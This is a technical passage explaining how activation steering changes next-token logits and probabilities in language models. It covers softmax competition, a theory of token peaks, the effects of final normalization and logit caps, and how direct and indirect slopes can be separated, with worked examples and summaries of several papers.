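The mean can't fall as α grows, because probability keeps moving towards tokens with higher slopes. Differentiating it gives

dm/dα = Σ p(r, α) (s(r) − m(α))²

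which is the variance of the slopes under the current probabilities. A variance is never negative. The second derivative of log p is minus this variance, so log p is concave: its graph never bends upwards. A concave curve that has started to fall can't rise again, so log p has at most one peak, and so does p.

As α increases over its whole range, the mean slope rises from the lowest slope in the vocabulary to the highest. The tokens with the highest slope therefore always gain probability, and those with the lowest slope always lose it. Every other token's probability peaks exactly once, at the α where the mean slope equals the token's own slope, so tokens with lower slopes peak at lower α. Some peak at negative α, so their probability only falls in a sweep upward from 0.

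In the three-token example, "tired" holds nearly all the probability at α = 0, so the mean slope is only 0.04 and the log-probability of "happy" rises almost as fast as its logit. The probability of "happy" peaks when the mean slope reaches 2, the slope of its own logit. "Tired" has a slope 2 below that and "ecstatic" a slope 0.8 above it, so the mean equals 2 when "ecstatic" is 2.5 times as likely as "tired". The logit of "ecstatic" minus that of "tired" is −7 + 2.8α, and setting this equal to log 2.5 gives α = 2.83. A peak requires a third token. With only two, the mean slope always lies between their slopes, so the token with the larger slope keeps gaining probability, which is why the earlier two-token sweep gave an S-curve with no reversal.

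A reversal in a token's probability or rank is therefore not evidence of a nonlinear readout. On a single prompt with linear logits, however, a token's probability cannot peak twice, and a token that loses first place cannot regain it. A log-probability curve also cannot bend upwards, although the probability itself can, as it does at first for "happy", which rises from 0.018 to 0.118 to 0.445.

### A model in which ordinary predictions give the slopes

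So far we have taken the slopes as given. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive them from training data in a model simple enough to solve. They divide the vocabulary into concepts of equal size that share no tokens, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. A token has one probability after contexts of its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts. The model replaces the transformer with a freely adjustable vector for each context and a single matrix that turns this vector into logits. They assume training is perfect, so the model's predictions match the frequencies in the data exactly.

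The attribute direction is a difference of means over two equally large groups of contexts. Their central quantity is M(z), which they call the log-odds of token z. It equals

M(z) = (mean of log p(z) after contexts with the concept) − (mean of log p(z) after contexts without it)

Because the matrix is linear, adding a difference between mean activations adds the corresponding difference between mean logits. Logits equal log-probabilities up to a shared constant, so the probability after the push is proportional to

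p(z, 0) · exp(α M(z))

So M(z) is the token slope, apart from a constant that all tokens share. In this model, a researcher could work out the whole sweep from the predictions on unsteered text.

The vocabulary in the paper's example has three lowercase, three uppercase and three Greek letters. After any context, the model gives 90% of the probability to the context's own alphabet and 5% to each of the other two, split equally among each alphabet's letters. A lowercase letter therefore has probability 0.3 after lowercase contexts and 0.0167 after others, a ratio of 18. If the comparison contexts are all uppercase, M is log 18 = 2.89 for lowercase letters, −2.89 for uppercase letters, and 0 for Greek letters, which are equally unlikely in both groups. If half the comparison contexts are uppercase and half are Greek, M is −1.45 for both of those alphabets. The choice of comparison group thus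 changes the slopes of tokens outside the target concept but not the target's own slope.

Pushing an uppercase context along the lowercase-minus-uppercase direction raises the lowercase letters' total probability from 0.05 at α = 0 to 0.45 at α = 0.5 and 0.90 at α = 1, where the model predicts exactly as it would after a lowercase context. The Greek letters' total roughly doubles, from 0.05 to 0.105 at α = 0.5, then returns to 0.05 at α = 1 and shrinks towards 0 after that. No Greek context was used to compute the vector, and the Greek letters gain at first only because the uppercase letters lose probability faster than the lowercase letters gain it.

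Theorem 3.3 of the paper describes this for single tokens. As α increases, the probability of target tokens with the highest M always rises, and that of off-target tokens with the lowest M always falls. The probability of every token with an M in between rises to a single peak and then falls. These results follow from linear logits alone, as the derivation above shows. The theorem also states that off-target tokens always peak at a smaller α than target tokens do. This further requires M to be positive for every target token and zero or negative for every other token, which follows from the assumption that tokens are likelier after contexts of their own concept. The mean slope increases with α, so it reaches the off-target slopes first.

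Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that a middle range of α should be useful, where the model already favours target tokens but hasn't yet put nearly all the probability on a few of them. They suggest choosing α separately for each prompt, because the baselines differ between prompts and so the peaks lie at different values of α. They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that an abstract concept rarely corresponds to a fixed set of tokens.

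### Tests on eleven models and twelve concepts

They then looked for the same patterns in eleven real language models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. The others were three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, two smaller versions of Qwen 3, and 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. The twelve concepts included traits such as joy, evil, depression and sycophancy, and topics such as maths and medicine.

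For each concept, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts that express it. The comparison texts were either 500 texts on the opposite concept or 500 that the model under test produced from an empty prompt. The researchers averaged the activations over each text, took the difference between the two sets' means, and added it, scaled by α, at every position of the prompt, usually at a middle layer. They then picked the eight most likely next tokens at α = 200 and tracked their probabilities across the sweep of α.

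Most of these tokens rose and fell, and a few rose throughout, as the theorem predicts. The pattern also appeared when the researchers rescaled the vector to a standard length, pushed only the last position, or built the vector from just ten pairs of texts. The tokens that ended near the top usually fitted the concept:

| Concept | Some of the ten most likely tokens at α = 200 |
|---|---|
| Joy | happiness, ecstatic, joyful, laughter |
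| Evil | horrifying, destruction, murderous, deadly |
| Maths | algebra, geometric, irrational, Pythagorean |
| Lying | absurd, ridiculous, thieves, truth |

The list for lying is the loosest, and it includes "truth". A direction that raises many related words can raise any one of them less than the others, so a researcher who tracks only "joyful" might see its probability peak and decline even as the model's predictions shift toward joyful words overall.

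These rises and falls are good evidence that tokens compete as described, but weak evidence that the logits are linear, because nonlinear logits can also produce peaks. A stricter test is whether the tokens that dominate at large α are the ones with extreme values of M. This was true when the researchers pushed the last layer, but generally not when they pushed intermediate layers. At the last layer, little except the final normalization comes between the push and the unembedding, so there is little that could make the linear model fail. The normalization, which the simplified model leaves out, also determines the values the logits approach at very large α.

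Early layers fitted less well. Tokens still peaked or came to dominate, but fewer of them were related to the concept. Across many later layers, M(z) may no longer reliably predict how a token responds.

### The total probability of a concept

Single tokens rise and fall, but the total for the target concept need not. Theorem 3.6 concerns this total. Write F for the probability of all tokens in a concept taken together. Adding up the derivatives of the single tokens gives

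dF/dα = F (1 − F) × (mean slope inside the concept − mean slope outside it)

where both means again weight the tokens by their probabilities. For the target concept, every slope inside is higher than every slope outside, so F always rises. If the gap between the means were constant, F would follow the logistic S-curve exactly. The theorem states the result with the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, which is the same S-curve stretched to run from −1 to 1.

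The gap generally isn't constant. In the nine-letter example, it starts at 5.6 and shrinks towards 2.9 as the uppercase letters disappear from the outside mean. The curve is therefore a tanh of a quantity that is not linear in α, and the log-odds of the lowercase letters against everything else flatten as α grows, even though every logit is linear in α. Only the logit difference between two individual tokens has to be linear, so testing whether a concept's total log-odds are linear would wrongly reject a linear readout.

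For a concept that contains neither the highest nor the lowest value of M, such as the Greek letters here, the theorem implies that the total probability tends to 0 as α becomes very large in either direction. The paper's prose describes the total as returning to its unsteered value, which doesn't match the formula.

To test the S-curve, Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each α, and used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether each completion expressed the concept. This measures whole completions rather than the next token, so it tests the theorem only indirectly. Most curves were roughly S-shaped. The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, and erratic at early layers. Three instruction-tuned judge models gave similar curves, but a small base model was an unreliable judge.

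In some cases the curve rose, dipped and rose again. In one such case, Gemma 3 1B steered towards evil, the researchers found that the early rise came from completions with words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted as evil. They added examples of sadness and gloom that should not count as evil to the judge's prompt, and most of the early spike disappeared. They also report that, over some ranges of α, punctuation marks can become the most likely tokens and displace words related to the concept.

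Linear logits can produce such a dip. Suppose that four tokens compete: a neutral word, "sad", a full stop and "cruel", with baselines of 0, −2, −8 and −18 and slopes of 0, 4, 8 and 12. A lenient judge who counts both "sad" and "cruel" as evil would see the following totals:

| α | "Sad" and "cruel" together | "Cruel" alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
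| 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The full stop has a slope between those of the two words, so it becomes the most likely token after "sad" has peaked and before "cruel" overtakes it. If only "cruel" counts as a match, the probability of a match rises steadily. Unlike a single token's probability, a group's total probability can peak more than once, unless, as in the theorem, every token in the group has a higher slope than every token outside it.

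The paper presents its S-curve as consistent with *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2024), which steered Llama 2 and Mistral models towards concepts such as humour, truthfulness and compliance, and used other models to judge the completions. The two results agree only loosely. Von Rütte and colleagues assumed a tanh curve and fitted it to their data because the effect seemed proportional to α until the concept was always present or always absent, but many other curves would level off in the same way. They also pushed between 8 and 32 layers at once and rescaled each activation to its original length, rather than adding αd at one layer.

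Their results also varied widely between concepts. In the base Mistral model, the best vector for compliance raised the share of compliant completions from 0.00 to 0.98 across the range in which the text stayed fluent. For creativity, the share rose only from 0.30 to 0.43, which shows so little of the S-curve that a straight line would fit about as well as a tanh.

Park and colleagues' theory predicts that a push along one concept leaves the probability of an independent concept unchanged. This appears to conflict with Theorem 3.6, in which the probabilities of other concepts generally change. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the two models' assumptions and definitions of a concept's probability. The definitions alone can account for much of it. Park and colleagues compare two words within a pair, such as "King" and "king". If "queen" gains on both words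 equally, both lose probability while the ratio between them stays the same. In the nine-letter example, the ratio between any two Greek letters also stays the same, although their total probability doubles and then vanishes.

### Tokens that never reach first place

A target may never reach rank 1, however far the sweep goes. Each token with a lower slope sets a minimum α, where the target overtakes it, and each token with a higher slope sets a maximum α, where that token overtakes the target. The target ranks first at some α only if the largest minimum is below the smallest maximum and the target starts ahead of every token with the same slope. In the first version of the "happy" example, the largest minimum is 2 and the smallest maximum is 3.75. When "tired" starts at 10, the largest minimum rises to 4.5 while the smallest maximum stays at 3.75, so "happy" never ranks first.

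A weighted average of the rivals' logits also shows why "happy" never ranks first when "tired" starts at 10. The slope of "happy" is 2, which is the average of the slopes of "tired" and "ecstatic" with weights of 2/7 and 5/7. The same weighted average of their logits is 1.43 + 2α, which is above the logit of "happy", 1 + 2α, at every α. The larger of two numbers is never below their weighted average, so at least one rival is always ahead. On a prompt where "tired" starts at 5, the average is only 2α, and "happy" has the highest logit for some values of α. Whether a token fails in this way therefore depends on the prompt as well as the direction.

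A token's unembedding row can also prevent it from ever ranking first alone, whatever the prompt or direction. Suppose that the unembedding has no added constants and that the target's row lies inside the convex hull of other tokens' rows, meaning that it is a weighted average of them with positive weights. The target's logit is then the same weighted average of those tokens' logits for any vector that enters the unembedding, so it can never be higher than all of them. For example, if three tokens have rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) and the target has row (0, 0), the three tokens' logits always add up to 0 and the target's logit is always 0. The three logits can't all be negative, so the target never ranks first alone.

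Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved this result in *Stolen Probability* and looked for its effects in small language models of an older type, with output vectors of 50 to 200 entries. They used an approximate method to find words inside the hull, took the highest probability the model gave each one on the training text, and averaged the 500 highest of these figures. In one type of model with 50-entry vectors, the average was 0.004%, against 44.3% for words the method did not place inside the hull. The effect weakened with size. In the other type of model they tested, with 200-entry vectors, the two averages were 40.0% and 97.3%.

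In larger models, tokens that can never come first are rare. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, call such tokens "unargmaxable", after argmax, which picks the highest-scoring option. Their method gives a definite answer for each token and allows for added constants in the output layer. It searches for a vector that satisfies one inequality for every rival token, and the token is unargmaxable if no such vector exists. They found no unargmaxable tokens in seven language models, including GPT-2, but found some in 13 of 143 translation models. Nearly all of these were single characters, garbled text or other rare fragments. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that the same code found none in two more language models.

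Grivas and colleagues searched for a vector that would put each token first, starting with the token's own row in the output matrix and adjusting it if another token scored higher. For the language models, this took fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average, so some vector close to a token's own row will usually put that token first. A difference of means for joy need not point along the row for "happy". If "happy" never reaches rank 1 in a sweep, the likely cause is therefore the combination of direction and prompt, rather than that no vector could put "happy" first.

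## How the final normalization makes logits level off or fall back

In a real transformer, even a push at the last layer goes through one nonlinear step, the final normalization. This step divides the activation by its own length, so a push that lengthens the activation also increases the divisor. As the push grows, a logit that would otherwise change in a straight line can level off, or rise and then fall, even if attention and feed-forward layers play no part.

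### The curve that the division produces

RMSNorm, the version used in the Llama models, replaces an activation x with

√n · x / ‖x‖

and then multiplies each entry by a fixed, learned gain. Here n is the number of entries and ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The gains and the factor √n are the same for every activation, so they can be folded into each token's row of the unembedding. Call the resulting vector w(t). The logit is then

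z(t) = w(t) · x / ‖x‖

If ‖x‖ never changed, the logits would be a linear readout of x. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) treats the normalization's scale as a given factor in this way, so that the logits split into a sum with one term per layer. But the scale varies from token to token, so no fixed linear map can represent the normalization (*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, 2026). A sweep also changes the scale as it pushes x along the attribute direction.

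Suppose that a researcher pushes the last activation h, which has length H, along a direction d that has length 1 and is at right angles to h. By Pythagoras's theorem, the length of h + αd is √(H² + α²). Writing a for w(t) · h and s for w(t) · d gives

z(t, α) = (a + sα) / √(H² + α²)

The numerator is the straight line of a linear readout. At α = 0 the logit is a/H and its slope is s/H. For very large α, both a and H become negligible and the logit tends to s. Its derivative is

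dz/dα = (sH² − aα) / (H² + α²)^(3/2)

If a and s are both positive, the logit rises to a peak of √(a²/H² + s²) at α = sH²/a, then falls back toward its limit, s. If s is positive but a is zero or negative, the logit keeps rising for every α above 0 and levels off at s.

In this example, H = 10, the target token has a = 20 and s = 4, and a rival token has a = 50 and s = 0. The last column applies when these are the only two tokens.

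| α | Target's logit | Rival's logit | Logit difference | Target's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 5.00 | −3.00 | 0.047 |
| 7.5 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 4.24 | 3.54 | 0.71 | 0.670 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0.903 |
| 50 | 4.31 | 0.98 | 3.33 | 0.966 |
| limit | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.982 |

The target's logit peaks at α = 20 and then declines, even though each step adds the same vector. The rival's readout vector is at right angles to the push, so the numerator of its logit stays at 50. The divisor grows, so the logit falls from 5 towards 0.

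The logit difference has no peak. It follows the same formula as a single logit, but with the differences in a and s, here −30 and 4, and a negative a rules out an overshoot. When h is at right angles to d, the normalization can therefore make a rising logit difference fall back only if the target was already ahead at α = 0. If h is not at right angles to d, the same formula holds with α measured from the point in the sweep where the activation is at right angles to d, so a prompt whose activation initially points away from the attribute can start with the target behind and still overshoot.

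The curve is easier to picture as a rotation. The push turns the activation towards d by an angle θ whose tangent is α/H, and the logit can be written as

z(t, α) = (a/H) cos θ + s sin θ

As α goes from 0 to infinity, the activation turns through 90 degrees. A push of length H turns it 45 degrees, and a push of length 10H turns it 84 degrees. Each further equal step in α turns it less, so the logit levels off. The target's logit peaks at 63 degrees, where the activation is as closely aligned with the target's readout vector as the push can make it. Pushing further turns the activation away from that vector, and the logit falls.

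The ratio α/H therefore determines how much the normalization matters. A push at right angles to the activation lengthens it by 0.5% if the push is a tenth as long as the activation, 12% if half as long, and 41% if equally long. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the strength of its pushes as a fraction of the activation's length, from 0 to 1, because a fixed α could be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. For the final normalization, the push should be compared with the length of the last activation. The residual stream usually grows from layer to layer, so a push that is half as long as the activation at layer 12 may be a much smaller fraction of the last activation's length.

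### Ranks follow the linear case, but probabilities do not

The divisor is the same positive number for every token, so it can't change the order of the logits. Tokens therefore overtake each other exactly where the numerators cross. In the example, 20 + 4α equals 50 at α = 7.5, whatever the value of H. The earlier results about ranks still hold under RMSNorm, including the result that any two tokens cross at most once.

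Probabilities behave differently because they depend on the sizes of the gaps between logits. Under a linear readout, the target's lead over the rival would grow without limit, and the target's probability would tend to 1. With the normalization, the lead tends to 4 and the probability to 0.982. In a full vocabulary, the probability of each token t tends to exp(s(t)) divided by the sum of exp(s(r)) over all tokens r, so no token's probability tends to 0.

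Under RMSNorm, a token's probability can reverse direction even when only two tokens compete, which is impossible with linear logits. If the target starts 3 logits ahead in the example, so that the difference in a is 30, its lead grows to 5 at α = 13.3 and then shrinks towards 4. Its probability rises from 0.953 to 0.993 and then falls back towards 0.982. A log-probability curve can also bend upwards under RMSNorm, which linear logits rule out as well. The rival's curve in the table does this as it falls from −0.05 and levels off at −4.02. Neither pattern is therefore evidence that the later layers respond nonlinearly.

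A push can change the probabilities even when s is 0 for every token. In that case it only lengthens the activation, so the final normalization shrinks all the logits towards 0 and flattens the distribution. Suppose that a target is 6 logits behind its only rival. If a push along such a direction doubles the length of the activation, the gap halves to 3 and the target's probability rises about nineteenfold, from 0.0025 to 0.047, though the target still ranks second.

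Some neurons in trained models work largely in this way. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a final-layer neuron with large output weights that have little overlap with the unembedding. Raising its activation sharply increased the scale of the final LayerNorm and flattened the next-token distribution, but mostly kept the tokens in the same order. In some cases, raising the activation made the distribution less flat, so the mechanism may be more complicated.

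*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) tested the divisor's role more directly. It fixed a neuron at its average activation and measured the effect on the output twice, once with the normalization scale free to change and once with it held constant. The two measurements differed substantially for six selected confidence regulation neurons, and in some cases the effect with a constant scale was only a small fraction of the total. The normalization scale can be held constant in the same way during a steering sweep.

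### Bias terms and capped logits

LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, differs from RMSNorm in two ways. It subtracts the average of the entries before dividing by their standard deviation, and after applying the gains it adds a fixed vector, called the bias. Subtracting the average is a linear step and the standard deviation plays the part of the length, so the shape of the curve is the same. The bias, however, adds a constant b(t) to each token's logit after the division:

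z(t, α) = (a + sα) / √(H² + α²) + b(t)

A growing divisor shrinks the first term but not the second, so it can change the order of the tokens. Suppose the target from the example has no constant, and another token has a = 0, s = 0 and a constant of 4.2, so its logit is always 4.2. The target's logit rises above 4.2 at α = 9.4, peaks at 4.47, and falls below 4.2 again at α = 88.1 as it declines toward 4. The logits of two tokens can therefore cross twice, and a token can regain first place. Constants in the output layer have the same effect. A double crossing in GPT-2 is therefore weaker evidence about the later layers than one in a Llama model.

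Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, has another nonlinear step after the unembedding. It replaces each logit z with

30 · tanh(z / 30)

which is close to z for small logits and never goes beyond ±30. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) notes that Gemma 2 also applies a cap of 50 inside its attention layers. Such caps are not universal. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examined fourteen models from the GPT-2, Pythia, SmolLM2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, and only the Gemma 2 model caps its final logits.

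The tanh function always increases, so the cap keeps the tokens in order, but it compresses gaps between large logits. Uncapped logits of 0 and 10 become 0 and 9.6, while uncapped logits of 40 and 50 become 26.1 and 27.9, so the second gap shrinks from 10 to 1.8. Adding a constant to every logit before the cap therefore changes the probabilities in Gemma 2. A push that raises all the uncapped logits equally can flatten the distribution, and the logit difference measured after the cap will include that effect.

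This happens at logit values the model often produces. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the uncapped logits of the two answers they compared had a median size of 1.4 times the cap, or about 42. At that point, raising the uncapped logit by 1 raises the capped logit by only about 0.22. For studies of Gemma 2's later layers, it is therefore better to plot the logits before the cap. Inverting the tanh recovers them from the model's ordinary output.

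Their experiments also show how nonlinear the normalization and the cap make the response. They ran a model on two sentences that call for different answers, such as "any" and "some", and copied the output of the last layer at the last position from one run into the other. Only the normalization, the unembedding and any cap come after that point. They compared the actual change in the logit difference with a linear prediction based on the slope halfway between the two activations. In Gemma 2, the prediction was off by a median of about 6% with the cap and about 3% without it. The medians for large models from three other families were between 2.5% and 4%.

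The final normalization therefore makes little difference to a straight-line prediction between two ordinary activations. The figures do not apply to steering with large α, which can rotate an activation much further than swapping one sentence for another does.

The cap and the normalization also interact. The average of two different vectors of equal length is shorter than either, so the normalization enlarges it more. Halfway between the two activations, Gemma 2's uncapped logits were typically about 1.3 further from zero than a straight line would put them, and the cap is flatter at those values. Tanyel and Ayvaz offer this as an exploratory explanation of why linear predictions underestimate the effects they measured in that model.

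### When the push outweighs the prompt

A push at an earlier layer also changes what all the later layers compute. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that these changes stop mattering if the push is large enough. Their Proposition 4.1 covers a transformer in which αd is added at every position of the prompt. As α grows, the logits tend to

u(t) · N(d)

which is what the model would produce if d itself were the last activation. For large negative α, they tend to the same expression with −d in place of d. The prompt does not appear in either limit.

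The proof writes the last activation as

h + αd + R(α)

where h is the activation at the pushed layer and R(α) is the sum of everything the later layers add. Each of these layers normalizes the residual stream before its attention and feed-forward parts use it. However large α becomes, these parts receive vectors of a limited size, so their outputs are limited in size too. There are only finitely many layers, so R(α) stays bounded. The push αd keeps growing until h and R(α) are negligible beside it. The final normalization then divides by the total length, which leaves only the direction of d.

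The simple formula has the same property, since the limits of 4 and 0 in the table are the tokens' values of s and do not depend on a or H. The logits approach these limits slowly. For large α, the remaining gap is roughly a/α, so halving it requires doubling α. At α = 50, five times the length of the original activation, the target's logit is still 0.31 above its limit.

The proof requires that the layers normalize their inputs but not the residual stream itself. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* notes that the stream can grow without limit in such models, but not in models that normalize after each layer, where the push could not outgrow everything else in the stream. If the model uses LayerNorm, the entries of d must also not all be equal, because LayerNorm would then remove the push entirely when it subtracts their average.

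By the same reasoning, a push at the last position alone gives the same limit for the next-token logits. A push only at earlier positions does not, because αd then never enters the last position's residual stream. Everything in that stream, including the later layers' response, stays bounded, so the logits at large α can still depend on the prompt. Turner and colleagues worked in this second setting when they measured token probabilities only at positions they had not modified.

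Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a million tokens of web text to test one consequence of the limit. They measured the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log-probability the model assigns to the actual next token. It rose as α moved away from 0 in either direction and then levelled off, as the proposition predicts. But it would also level off if each prompt's logits approached their own limit. Comparing the logits of different prompts at the same large α would be a more direct test.

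In the experiments, M(z), the slope predicted from the model's ordinary output, reliably identified the dominant tokens only when the push was at the last layer. The limit may also explain this. In the limit, a token's rank depends on its readout vector times d, whereas M(z) comes from the model's complete predictions and so includes whatever the later layers compute from the attribute.

### Why average agreement can return to 0.5

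Logits that no longer depend on the prompt have a predictable effect on tests that average over many questions. Suppose that a model answers only "Yes" or "No", and that a large push makes the probability of "Yes" equal to p on every question. If "Yes" is the correct answer to a fraction f of the questions, the average probability of the correct answer is

f p + (1 − f)(1 − p)

With f = 0.5, this equals 0.5 for any p. A model that assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.98 on every question scores 0.98 on half of the questions and 0.02 on the other half. Logit differences also average to zero, because the correct answer's logit is 3.9 higher than the wrong answer's on half the questions and 3.9 lower on the rest. The average curve therefore returns to chance even though the model is confident on every question.

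This may be why average agreement fell back towards 0.5 at the largest coefficients in the persona experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, which had this balance of answers. This explanation is an inference, because the proposition doesn't show that a coefficient of 5 or 10 is large enough to bring a model near the limit, and the answers could have become unrelated to the questions for another reason. An unbalanced set of questions would help separate these explanations. If "Yes" were correct for 70% of them and p were 0.98, the average would tend to 0.69.

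The same reasoning suggests why the persona's effect would rise and then fall. Before the final division, αd contributes the same amount to the "Yes" minus "No" difference on every question, so it can't favour the persona's answer both when that answer is "Yes" and when it is "No". Any consistent shift towards the persona's answer must come from R(α), where the later layers can combine the persona with the question. R(α) is bounded while the length of the last activation keeps growing, so once R(α) has nearly stopped changing, its contribution to the logit difference shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/α.

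### Changing the angle and the length separately

Adding a vector to an activation changes both its direction and its length. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) varied the two separately. They used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and four datasets covering truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. For each dataset, they computed a difference of means, rescaled it to length 1, and steered with it at a layer three quarters of the way through the model.

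They first checked whether the information about each attribute lies in an activation's direction or its length. Linear probes trained on activations rescaled to length 1 were within one percentage point of probes trained on the original activations in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Probes that received only the length scored between 45% and 58%, close to chance. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model, the three accuracies for sentiment in short film reviews were 92.4%, 92.5% and 53.4%. This would be expected if the model uses these attributes after a normalization, which discards the length.

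In the main comparison, they rotated each activation to a chosen angle with d and then scaled its length by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. They specified the angle by its cosine, which is 0 at right angles to d and 1 along it. If an activation starts at right angles to d, plain addition reaches a cosine of 0.7 when the push is about as long as the activation. They then measured the change in a task score, such as the share of positive continuations, and the perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy) on ordinary text relative to the unsteered model.

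| Cosine with d | Relative perplexity at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2 times the original length | Change in task score at the same lengths, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10, 1.10, 1.12 | 2.0, 1.6, 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76, 1.71, 1.69 | 6.5, 6.0, 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.8, 8.0, 6.2 | 6.7, 6.7, 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 263, 152, 84 | 2.3, 3.5, 4.8 |

The angle affected the task score much more than the length did. At a cosine of 0.7, however, making the activation 20% longer cut the relative perplexity from 152 to 84. If the final normalization were the only step after the push, the length would make no difference, because the division would cancel it. The effect of length must therefore involve the later layers.

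Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that turning an activation strongly while keeping its length fixed leaves less room for other information the model needs. Another possibility follows from the boundedness argument. Each later layer normalizes its input, so lengthening the activation does not increase the layer's output in proportion. That output becomes a smaller share of the final sum, which might reduce the damage when later layers respond to an unusual input.

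The researchers also added αd with and without rescaling the result to its original length, and the two methods gave similar task scores and perplexities across strengths. The first comparison might have suggested a clearer difference, because at a cosine of 0.7, plain addition lengthens an activation that started at right angles to d by 40%. One possible reason for the similarity is that the length experiment set the same angle at every token, whereas a fixed α produces a range of angles.

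The width of that range depends partly on how much the activations vary in length. At the steering layer, the standard deviation of the length at the last prompt token was 6% to 9% of the mean in the Llama and Qwen models, but 53% in Gemma 2. The same α can therefore turn the activation for one Gemma prompt much further than for another. In every model, the lengths varied least after the last layer. The final normalization should therefore start to bend the curves of different prompts at more similar values of α than the lengths at the steering layer suggest.

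These experiments measured task scores and perplexity, so they don't show whether individual logits follow the predicted curve. A researcher could check by plotting each logit against the angle θ by which steering has turned the last activation. If only the normalization bends the curve, the points should lie on (a/H) cos θ + s sin θ, with a and s fixed by the unembedding and the unsteered activation.

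## The direct path to the unembedding and the path through later layers

Pushing an activation partway through the network can change the logits directly, through the residual stream, or indirectly, through what later layers add in response. Two directions can therefore produce the same logit curve even if one already points towards the target token's readout vector and the other does so only after later layers transform it.

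### Splitting the slope

As before, write the last activation as

x(α) = h + αd + R(α)

where R(α) is the later layers' contribution. Write R′(0) for the rate at which it starts to change as α moves away from 0. If the divisor in the final normalization stayed at H, the length of the unsteered last activation, the token slope at α = 0 would be

s(t) = w(t) · d / H + w(t) · R′(0) / H

The first term is the direct part and the second is the indirect part. The divisor also changes, which adds a third term, −g z(t, 0), where g is the proportional rate at which the push lengthens the last activation. If g is 0.05, this term shrinks every logit towards 0 at an initial rate of 5% per unit of α. It cancels from the logit difference between two tokens that have equal logits at α = 0.

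The direct part of the slope exists only if the researcher pushes the activation at the last position. Turner and colleagues did not push that position when they measured token probabilities, so the whole slope was indirect.

The indirect part can account for the whole slope, even when the curve is a straight line. Suppose that activations have two entries, that the joy direction is (3, 0), and that the readout vector of "happy" minus that of "sad" is (0, 2). The direct part of the slope is 0, because the joy direction changes only the first entry and the logit difference depends only on the second. If a later layer adds half of the first entry to the second, each unit of α adds 1.5 to the second entry, and "happy" gains 3 logits on "sad" (leaving out the normalization).

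The Jacobian is the matrix of first derivatives that gives both parts together. The number in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the last activation changes as entry j of the pushed activation changes. In the example, the rows of the Jacobian J are (1, 0) and (0.5, 1). The 1s come from the residual stream and the 0.5 comes from the later layer. Multiplying J by d gives (3, 1.5), which is d plus the layer's response of (0, 1.5). In general,

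J d = d + R′(0)

so w(t) · J d / H is the direct and indirect parts added together. Standard machine-learning software can compute J d without building the full matrix, which has millions of entries in most models. It can also compute the vector v(t) = Jᵀ w(t), where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The dot product of v(t) with any direction, divided by H, gives the token's slope along that direction, so a researcher can screen many directions cheaply.

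The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt unless the later layers respond linearly. It also describes only very small pushes, so it can miss a response that starts at a larger α.

### Applying the unembedding early

The direct part can be computed without derivatives. A researcher can take an activation from the middle of the network and apply the final normalization and the unembedding to it, as if it were the last layer's output. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method in 2020 as the logit lens. It gives a provisional ranking of the next tokens when applied to h, and it ranks the tokens by the direct part of their slopes when applied to d (apart from any bias in the normalization).

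The logit lens assumes that a concept already lies along the direction it will have at the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarizes earlier evidence that this assumption often fails: the readings favour some tokens, are unreliable in early layers, and don't work at all on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. The tuned lens is meant to correct this by training a linear map plus a constant for each layer, so that its readings match the model's final output.

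*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used the plain logit lens to predict which concepts and layers respond to steering. Its main measure, A_lin, is the share of prompts on which the logit lens at a given layer ranks the correct next token first in the whole vocabulary. For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", the correct token is "France".

In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers (0 to 25 in Billa's numbering), A_lin was zero through layer 15 for all five types of task: arithmetic, geography, sequences, word transformations and analogies. It emerged between layers 18 and 24. For arithmetic, it rose from 0.004 at layer 20 to 0.264 at layer 21 and 0.686 at layer 23.

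To measure steering, Billa chose a target answer for each task and computed, at every layer, the difference in mean activations between prompts with that answer and prompts with other answers. Billa then added this vector to the activations for prompts with other answers and recorded the change in the target's probability. Layers with a higher A_lin generally steered better, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.87 across the five tasks. This is partly because A_lin and the steering effect both rise with depth. After controlling for depth, the pooled correlation was 0.51, and the correlation for geography alone was not statistically significant.

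### Which concepts respond

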